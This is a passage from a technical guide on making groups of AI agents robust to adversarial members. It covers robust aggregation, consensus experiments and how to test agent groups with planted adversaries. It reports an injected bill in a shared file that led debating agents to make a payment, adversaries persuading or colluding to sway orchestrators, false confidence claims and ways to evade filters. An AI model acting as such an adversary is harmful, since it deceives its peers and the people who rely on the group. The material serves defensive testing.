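Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, shuffles the updates, averages them in small batches and then applies the robust rule to the batch averages. If the server averages the hospitals in pairs, a pair with one hospital of each kind gives 0. The median of the five pairs is 0 in 95% of shuffles, which is much closer to 0.2 than 1 is. However, one adversary spoils its whole batch. Two adversaries among twelve clients are 17% of the group, but they can spoil two of six pairs, or 33%. In batches of three, they can spoil two of four, which is too many for a median. Small groups can tolerate little of this increase, and Malkani points out that the four heart hospitals could not use bucketing at all.

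Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates. If the server allows for one adversary among the ten hospitals (f = 1), the median after mixing is 0.33. The median rises to 0.5 when the server allows for two adversaries, 0.71 for three and 1 for four, at which point the children's hospitals have again lost all influence. The method therefore protects an honest minority only if it outnumbers the adversaries the server allows for.

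In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues compared the two remedies on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them adversarial. The clients held very different data. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without adversaries, the model reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
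| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing did best with every rule but still left a gap of about 19 to 28 points. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they record the best accuracy at any point in training, and a server without reliable test data could not determine when to stop.

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can be from a reference point. Suppose the reference point is 0 and the limit is 1. The ten hospitals' proposals are all within the limit, so the result is their true average, 0.2. If an eleventh client sends 1,000, the server counts it as 1, and the result rises only to 0.27. This explains why clipping did so little harm in the hospital study. It also did well in tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, reaching 91.5% accuracy under the mimic attack. Its weakness,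 shown in experiments by Raynal and Troncoso, is that small pushes in the same direction add up over many rounds.

A server can also reduce a suspect agent's weight instead of excluding the agent. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) does this for banks that train a credit model together. Each bank reports a score between 0 and 1 for how unequally its model treats two groups of people. The server subtracts this score from a constant slightly above 1 and weights the bank in proportion to the result. If the constant is 1.01, four banks score 0.1 and a fifth scores 0.8, the fifth bank keeps about 5% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting.

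This method lets every bank's customers keep some influence on the model. But it assumes that banks report their scores honestly, and a bank that lies can regain full weight. Trivedi and colleagues also found that it didn't contain the attacker when the honest banks' models were already unfair, because the attacker didn't stand out.

Some atypical members may be better off with a separate model. For example, a children's hospital may not want one designed mainly for adults. But adversaries can more easily gain a majority in a small group. If each member independently has a 20% chance of being adversarial, the risk of an adversarial majority is 0.7% in a group of thirteen and 10.4% in a group of three. Attackers could also pose as atypical to join the smaller group. An operator can limit the harm by using the separate model only for the members that helped train it.

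#### Appeal and probation

An appeal is a second test, so it works best when it uses different evidence from the first. In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose the operator gives the 58 rejected honest agents tasks with known answers, and 95% of these agents pass. Atypical agents then make up 9.8% of the honest membership, almost their original share.

Adversaries can also use appeals to get back in, so reinstated agents should go through the trial period described earlier. The operator should judge them by whether their unusual answers prove right, because judging them by whether they start to agree with the others would teach honest agents to hide what they know.

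### When a minority of AI agents is right

In the Colombian legal test described earlier, the vote among fifteen language models overruled at least one correct model on about 14% of questions. This figure overstates how much the group lost, because one of the fifteen may pick the right option by luck.

The best single model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the majority, which is stronger evidence. It must have disagreed with the majority on at least 6.2% of questions. If the operator had admitted models based on their agreement with the majority, a model that always gave the majority's answer would have scored higher than the best model despite being less accurate.

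Bugaud found a similar but smaller effect in a test with images. Neither experiment removed the dissenting models. Removing them would have been worse, because a model that is outvoted on one question can still be right about the next, and the operator can still treat its dissent as a sign that something may need checking.

In code review, the operator could treat an objection as a reason to look again instead of as a vote. But if each of thirteen honest reviewers wrongly objects to 2% of good changes, and their mistakes are independent, 23% of good changes will receive at least one objection. Waiting for two objections would cut this to under 3%, but it would ignore a back door that only one reviewer finds. An adversarial reviewer could also waste the operator's time by objecting to everything. Asking for evidence, such as a test that makes the program fail, reduces the time spent on unfounded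 objections and gives a lone honest reviewer a way to prove its point.

#### How choosing similar agents raises correlation

A filter that prefers agents similar to the rest can also make members more likely to turn adversarial together. Suppose 26 agents apply, eight of which run on the same model while the other eighteen each run on a model of their own. Every model has a 20% chance of being compromised, independently of the others.

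| | Random choice of 13 (typical result) | The 13 most similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the shared model | 4 | 8 |
| Members on other models | 9 | 5 |
| Expected adversarial share | 20% | 20% |
| Average correlation between two members | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Risk of an adversarial majority | 5.3% | 20% |

The similarity filter has nearly quadrupled the risk without changing the expected adversarial share, because one compromised model is now enough to give adversaries a majority. A filter that also catches some adversaries might still reduce the overall risk, but the operator can't tell from its detection rate alone and has to count the blocks among the agents that pass.

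### Recording exclusion losses by subgroup

An operator can measure these losses with agents that it already knows to be honest:

1. Define the subgroups before running the filter, using facts such as the type of data, the underlying model or the working method. Subgroups based on the filter's own suspicion score would only confirm its judgement.

2. Run the filter on the trusted agents without acting on the results. Record how many it rejects in each subgroup, and the share of each subgroup before and after.

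3. Give a range for each rate. If the filter rejects none of 20 atypical agents, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With only five agents, it could be 45%.

4. Measure what each subgroup contributes by running the group with and without it on the same cases. In a small group, leave out one member at a time, as in the hospital study, because a percentage based on two or three agents means little.

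5. Score each run on every subgroup's own cases as well as on the total, and record the worst result. Check for answers that never vary, since the diabetes model would have passed a check of its overall error rate.

6. Record how much influence the admitted members have. A member whose weight is close to zero belongs with the exclusions.

7. Repeat the measurements when the membership, the models or the cut-off changes. An agent that was typical of the old group may be the outlier in the new one.

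## Testing an AI agent group with planted adversaries

The risk calculations treat an adversarial agent as one bad vote. But language-model agents often talk before they decide, so an adversary can also persuade honest members to change their answers, or keep the discussion going until time runs out. Honest agents may adopt an answer just because others have given it. A group can therefore fail with fewer adversaries than the capture threshold, and the operator has to run the group to find out how often. The usual method is to plant adversaries by secretly instructing some members to work against the group, then record what happens.

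### How a minority changes honest agents' answers

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on groups of five agents that debate before a sixth, the orchestrator, decides. In one task, the agents had to update an address and do nothing else. Text planted in a shared file led them to a bill and an instruction to pay it. At first, two agents recommended paying and three did not. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the system made the payment. A single agent with the same task read the bill but did not pay it.

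Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how far one agent in three can move the others. Two copies of the model Llama-3.1-70B worked on hard maths problems with a third agent over five rounds. The researchers filled the third seat in three ways:

| Agent in the third seat | Final accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| Another copy of Llama-3.1-70B | 42% |
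| An honest agent on a different model | 71% |
| An adversarial agent on that different model | 22% |

The two honest agents could have outvoted the adversary if they had kept their correct answers. But after reading its first message, they changed their answers 44% of the time, compared with 12% in the group of three copies. Nine in ten of those changes ended in a wrong answer.

Including an honest agent that ran a different model also helped when an adversary was already present. In groups of one adversary and two honest copies of Llama, at least one agent later switched to a wrong answer on 31% of the problems that all the honest agents had first solved correctly. Replacing one of the honest copies with an honest agent running the other model cut this to 6%. The replacement was probably better at maths, so its ability may have contributed as much to the improvement as the difference in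 model.

Other groups were much harder to persuade. When Nilayam and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, an adversary running the same model raised the share of lost answers only from 8.7% to 9.1%. In the question-answering tests by Liu and colleagues, at most 3.3% of honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. An operator therefore can't assume that a persuasion rate measured in one group applies to another.

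### Groups that never reach a decision

In the number-agreement experiments described earlier, Berdoz and colleagues used two Qwen3 models and ran each setting 25 times, with a limit of 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even without adversaries, the share of runs reaching valid consensus fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Adding honest members can therefore lower the risk of an adversarial majority but raise the risk that the group reaches no decision.

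Success fell further when adversaries joined groups of eight honest agents. The stopping rule helps explain why these groups mostly ran out of time. A run ended early only if at least two-thirds of all the agents, including the adversaries, voted to stop. If adversaries never vote to stop, six of the eight honest agents must do so when there is one adversary, and seven when there are two. With three or four adversaries, all eight must vote to stop, so a single hesitant honest agent can stall the group.

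Warning agents about adversaries also made valid consensus less frequent. With the larger model and no adversaries present, groups reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention adversaries and in 59.1% when it said there might be some.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model. Some adversaries pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to stop the honest agents from agreeing. Under the one-third bound, a suitable procedure could tolerate up to seven adversaries here. But in 30 runs with six adversaries, the honest agents never all ended on the same number, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

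With a simple filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, the filter removed as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were adversaries. It also worked when it was set for six adversaries and there were only four, two or none. The bound describes what a well-designed procedure can achieve, and agents that are only told to cooperate may not follow such a procedure.

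The adversaries did not know about the filter, and it easily removed their extreme proposals. Anand and Pappas point out that adversaries could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Results from the smaller batches, of ten runs each, were also noisy. With two adversaries and no filter, groups agreed in 40% of runs with a limit of 10 rounds, 70% with 20 rounds and 20% with 30.

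### Why one paper reports that a group can tolerate six bad agents in seven

The report by Zheng and colleagues that groups of seven answered correctly with six "malicious" members appears to contradict Berdoz and colleagues, who found that even one adversary did serious damage. But the experiments tested different things:

| | Berdoz and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, first experiments |
|---|---|---|
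| Task | Agree on an arbitrary number | Answer a question that has a right answer |
| Success | All honest agents hold the same valid number when the game stops | The group's answer is correct |
| Honest agents | Eight on Qwen3-14B | One on GPT-4o-mini |
| Bad agents | One to four with instructions to prevent agreement | Up to six on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with ordinary helpful instructions |
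| Collusion | A shared aim but no agreed target | None |

An agent that tries to answer a maths question correctly often succeeds. On the school maths problems, with every agent able to read every other's answer, the group answered nine of the ten questions correctly. But 44 of its 70 first answers were correct. The honest agent can have supplied at most ten of these, so the six "malicious" agents must have given at least 34 correct first answers out of 60.

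The later experiment, which used confidence estimates from the models' internal activity, was harder because only one in seven first answers was correct. Its perfect score is a notable result for weak but honest agents, but an attacker running its own model could presumably supply false activity readings.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version of this method in which agents state their own confidence. Their adversaries gave poor answers and always claimed 100% confidence. The paper compares this with a method in which each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. The table shows how often the majority of a seven-member group was right after six rounds, when every agent could read every other's answers:

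| Problems | Honest agents | Adversaries | Agents state their own confidence | Agents score one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | 4 strong, 2 weak | 1 | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, a harder maths competition | 4 strong, 2 weak | 1 | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025, another hard maths competition | 4 on GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% |

In the last row, all four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion began. They were a majority, so a simple vote on first answers would have been right every time. Discussion lowered accuracy under both methods. With self-reported confidence, accuracy fell drastically even though the honest agents ran on a strong 2026 model. The better method also needs 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a simple vote.

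Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which replayed weak answers and lied about its confidence. A more skilful adversary might write wrong answers that other agents score highly. Still, the results show that the tolerance of six in seven doesn't hold when adversaries lie about their confidence.

### When something other than a vote makes the decision

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a wrong answer always wins a majority vote if more than half the members give it. In the groups that Liu and colleagues tested, however, the orchestrator read the agents' reasons and evidence before deciding. The table shows how often planted adversaries caused a group of five to give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly without them. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

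| Behaviour of the adversaries | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 3 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All support the same wrong answer | 14.8% | 17.0% | 28.3% |
| Each chooses its own wrong answer | 7.6% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Each sends different answers to different agents | – | – | 5.7% |

Three colluders would have won every majority vote, but they changed the orchestrator's decision in only 28.3% of cases. They did better than three adversaries that chose wrong answers independently, because scattered answers gave the orchestrator less reason to believe any one of them.

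The first column also gives a rough idea of the noise. A single adversary has nobody to collude with, so the difference between the two versions, 14.8% and 7.6%, must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. Judging by the percentages, only about 53 questions appear to have counted in each setting, so one question changes the result by almost two percentage points.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test of three colluders with newer models in every role. The rate fell to 6.9% with GPT-5 (about 4 of 58 questions) and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship (about 2 of 61). These counts are too small to show that Astra is safer than GPT-5, though both clearly did better than GPT-4o. Because the colluders also ran on the newer models, part of the improvement could have come from colluders that followed their adversarial instructions less faithfully.

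Relying on an orchestrator moves the risk to one agent. When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, the final answer was wrong every time. The group's risk of a wrong answer is therefore at least about as high as the chance that the orchestrator is compromised.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system with no single decision-maker. Some agents write answers and others, the evaluators, score them on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median and picks the answer with the highest combined score. In one test, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of colluders that gave full marks to a malicious answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six colluders and the malicious one with seven.

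The robust rule failed with seven colluders among fifteen evaluators, before adversaries were a majority, much as robust rules for model updates weaken when adversaries approach half the group. The test used only one question, and the malicious answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. It still ranked above some honest answers when there were three or more colluders, and a more convincing wrong answer might have won with fewer than seven.

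Jo and Park also compared accuracy on 100 exam questions. Their system answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on one leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. They assumed the outcomes of these votes instead of running them, and much of their system's advantage comes from assuming that each vote would accept a proposal ranked well below the best. The speed results are more useful. Their system took about 221 seconds however many adversaries there were, whereas designs that restart whenever a leader fails took longer with each adversarial leader.

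#### A verifier that already knows the answer

In the 50-question test with four colluding assistants, Bashir and colleagues also tried adding a verifier, a separate agent that checked the AI doctor's prescription against the guidelines:

| Doctor agent | Wrong prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Always accepts a consensus of more than three assistants | 100% |
| Has instructions to respect the majority | 98% |
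| Reasons without such instructions | 98% |
| Respects the majority, but a verifier checks the prescription | 0% |

The first result follows directly from the doctor's rule, because four assistants always agreed. The last follows almost as directly from the verifier's design, because the verifier could consult the same correct answers that the researchers used for marking. A hospital that already had the correct answers would not need the assistants' votes on those questions.

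The experiment shows that an independent check can overrule a false consensus. To test a realistic verifier, the researchers would have to hide the marking answers from it and give it only the sources it would have in real use. They would also need runs with honest assistants and runs with no assistants, to see how often the doctor departs from the exact guideline dose without an attack.

### Planning a test

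An operator who wants to test the code-review group before trusting it should use a copy of the system in which approvals have no effect, and prepare some code changes that are known to be good and others with a known back door. The honest agents should have the same instructions as in normal use, since a warning about adversaries can alter their behaviour.

#### Separate the size of the group from the adversarial share

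Berdoz and colleagues and Anand and Pappas kept the number of honest agents fixed and added adversaries. Each addition made the group larger and raised the adversarial share, so the results cannot show how much each change mattered. A grid keeps the two apart. This one gives the number of adversaries to plant:

| Members | No adversaries | 20% adversarial | 40% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
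| 15 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Each column shows how accuracy changes with group size at a constant share of adversaries, and each row shows how it changes with that share at a constant size. If accuracy falls as the group grows from 5 to 25 members even with no adversaries, the larger group has a coordination problem that better screening won't solve.

#### Compare colluding and uncoordinated adversaries

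For each point in the grid with two or more adversaries, the operator should run the test once with adversaries that support the same wrong decision and once with adversaries that act separately. This makes fourteen settings. The two versions should use the same models and, as far as possible, the same instructions, so that only the coordination differs.

Some adversaries should also know the group's decision rule and filter. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) compares an adversary that follows hidden instructions with one trained on 1,000 recorded interactions between a malicious agent and three honest ones. A filter that stops the simpler kind may still fail against an attacker that has studied the group.

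If the filter relies on past conduct, the operator should also vary how long adversaries stay in the same positions. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tests groups of three in which the adversaries either keep the same positions on every task or change positions at random. A record of past conduct can help a filter identify a member that always misbehaves, but it is less useful if an attacker takes over a different member each time.

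#### Check that the planted agents really attack

Planted adversaries do not always follow their instructions. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, between 8% and 13% of them failed to give the wrong answer at the start on two-option questions, and a strong correct argument sometimes persuaded them. If each of three adversaries has an independent 10% chance of answering honestly, at least one does so in 27% of runs, and those runs make the group look safer than it is.

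Nakamura and colleagues found that agents whose messages contained plans to collude often did not carry them out. The operator therefore has to record votes and other actions as well as messages. It should report results for all runs and, separately, for the runs in which every adversary followed its instructions.

#### Run the same case with the seat empty

The leave-out runs in the hospital study separated the harm done by an attack from the effect of losing an honest member, and the same control works for language-model agents. The operator runs each case with an honest agent in one seat, then with that seat empty, then with an adversary in it. The drop from the first run to the second is the effect of losing the honest agent, and the drop from the second to the third is the harm done by the attack.

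If a control run leaves the adversary's seat empty, a vote should still require the same number of approvals. If seven of thirteen members must approve a change, seven of the remaining twelve should still have to approve it. Otherwise, the control also changes the decision rule.

In the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, the adversary's measured effect depended heavily on the choice of control. The adversary lowered final accuracy by 49 percentage points compared with an honest agent on the different model, and by 20 points compared with a third copy of Llama. Neither figure isolates the effect of the attack, because the experiment had no runs with the adversary's seat left empty.

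Whether to add another agent also depends on the measure used. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the highest probability of being adversarial at which a newcomer is still worth adding. By their main measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, this limit is about 98%. By final accuracy, it is 29/49, or about 59%, because an honest newcomer raises accuracy by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20.

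The operator should also run each case twice with no adversary. A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so some answers will change without an attack. If 4% of correct answers become wrong between two clean runs, a rate of 5% under attack is little evidence of harm. Another easy control is to record the members' votes before they talk, so that the operator can check whether discussion helped.

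#### Count wrong decisions and stalled decisions separately

A single failure rate can hide the result that matters. Suppose two groups each review 300 changes that contain a back door:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the change | 204 | 249 |
| Approved the change | 6 | 36 |
| Reached no decision | 90 | 15 |
| Total failures | 32% | 17% |

Group B had about half as many failures, but it approved six times as many back doors. Group A is safer for changes to a password system, as long as the software leaves out undecided changes. Group B might suit work where delays are harmful and mistakes are easy to undo.

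The operator also needs to run the same test on good changes, because a group that rejects everything would never approve a back door. The record should include how many rounds each decision took, since an adversary can waste a lot of time without causing a timeout. It should also include any action the task did not call for. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, the orchestrator gave the right answer but also created a file nobody had asked for.

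#### Test the admission filter too

The operator can plant adversaries among the applicants to estimate the filter's detection rate. If the filter rejects 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for that kind of adversary. The estimate may not hold for attackers who behave differently from the planted ones. The test also doesn't measure how many real adversaries apply, so the operator has to estimate p another way.

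### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a group never fails in n independent runs. If its true failure rate were x, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − x)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that the operator can rule out at 95% confidence |
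|---|---|
| 25 | Above 11% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Above one in a million |

With no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to 1.6%, and the operator would then need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1%. Running all fourteen settings 300 times each takes 4,200 runs. An operator with a smaller budget could test the most worrying settings 300 times and the rest less often.

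Tests of this size cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a million decisions, the rate given earlier for blockchain committees. Confirming it would take three million runs, which would be slow and expensive, and the agents would probably have changed before the test ended. Such a claim has to rest on the probability calculation and its assumptions about p and independence.

The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 different changes ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the result depends mostly on the change, the test provides little more information than 30 runs. The operator could then rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% for new changes. Running 300 different changes once each is better.

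An operator comparing two settings also needs many runs, about 200 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. The experiments with 25 or 30 runs could reveal a collapse, but not a difference of this size.

These limits apply only to the attacks tested. A group that survives 300 runs against one kind of adversary may fail the first time it faces another. The operator should therefore add new attacks over time and repeat the test whenever the agents' models, their instructions or the decision rule change.

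### Combining test results with the calculated risk

A test cannot directly confirm a very low risk, but it can correct the calculation's assumption that adversaries do no harm until they have a majority. The calculation gives the chance that a group contains k adversaries, and the test measures how often such a group makes a harmful decision. Multiplying these two numbers for each k and adding the results gives the total risk of a harmful decision.

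The table does this for thirteen reviewers at p = 0.2. The failure rates in the third column are invented to show the method.

| Adversaries among 13 | Chance of this number | Harmful decisions in tests | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17.9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 15.4% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 25% | 1.7% |
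| 6 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 7 or more | 0.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Total | 100% | – | 7.1% |

The chance of an adversarial majority is 0.7%, but the total risk is ten times as high because smaller groups of adversaries are much more common and sometimes succeed. With these figures, the operator would gain more by making honest reviewers harder to persuade than by eliminating adversarial majorities.

If members tend to turn adversarial together, the operator can replace the second column with the probabilities from the beta-binomial model or from counting blocks. The test results stay the same as long as the planted adversaries behave like the real ones. The operator can also replace the measured rates in the third column with their upper confidence limits. For example, if 300 runs with two adversaries produce no harmful decisions, the upper limit is 1%, which alone adds almost 0.3 percentage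 points to the total.
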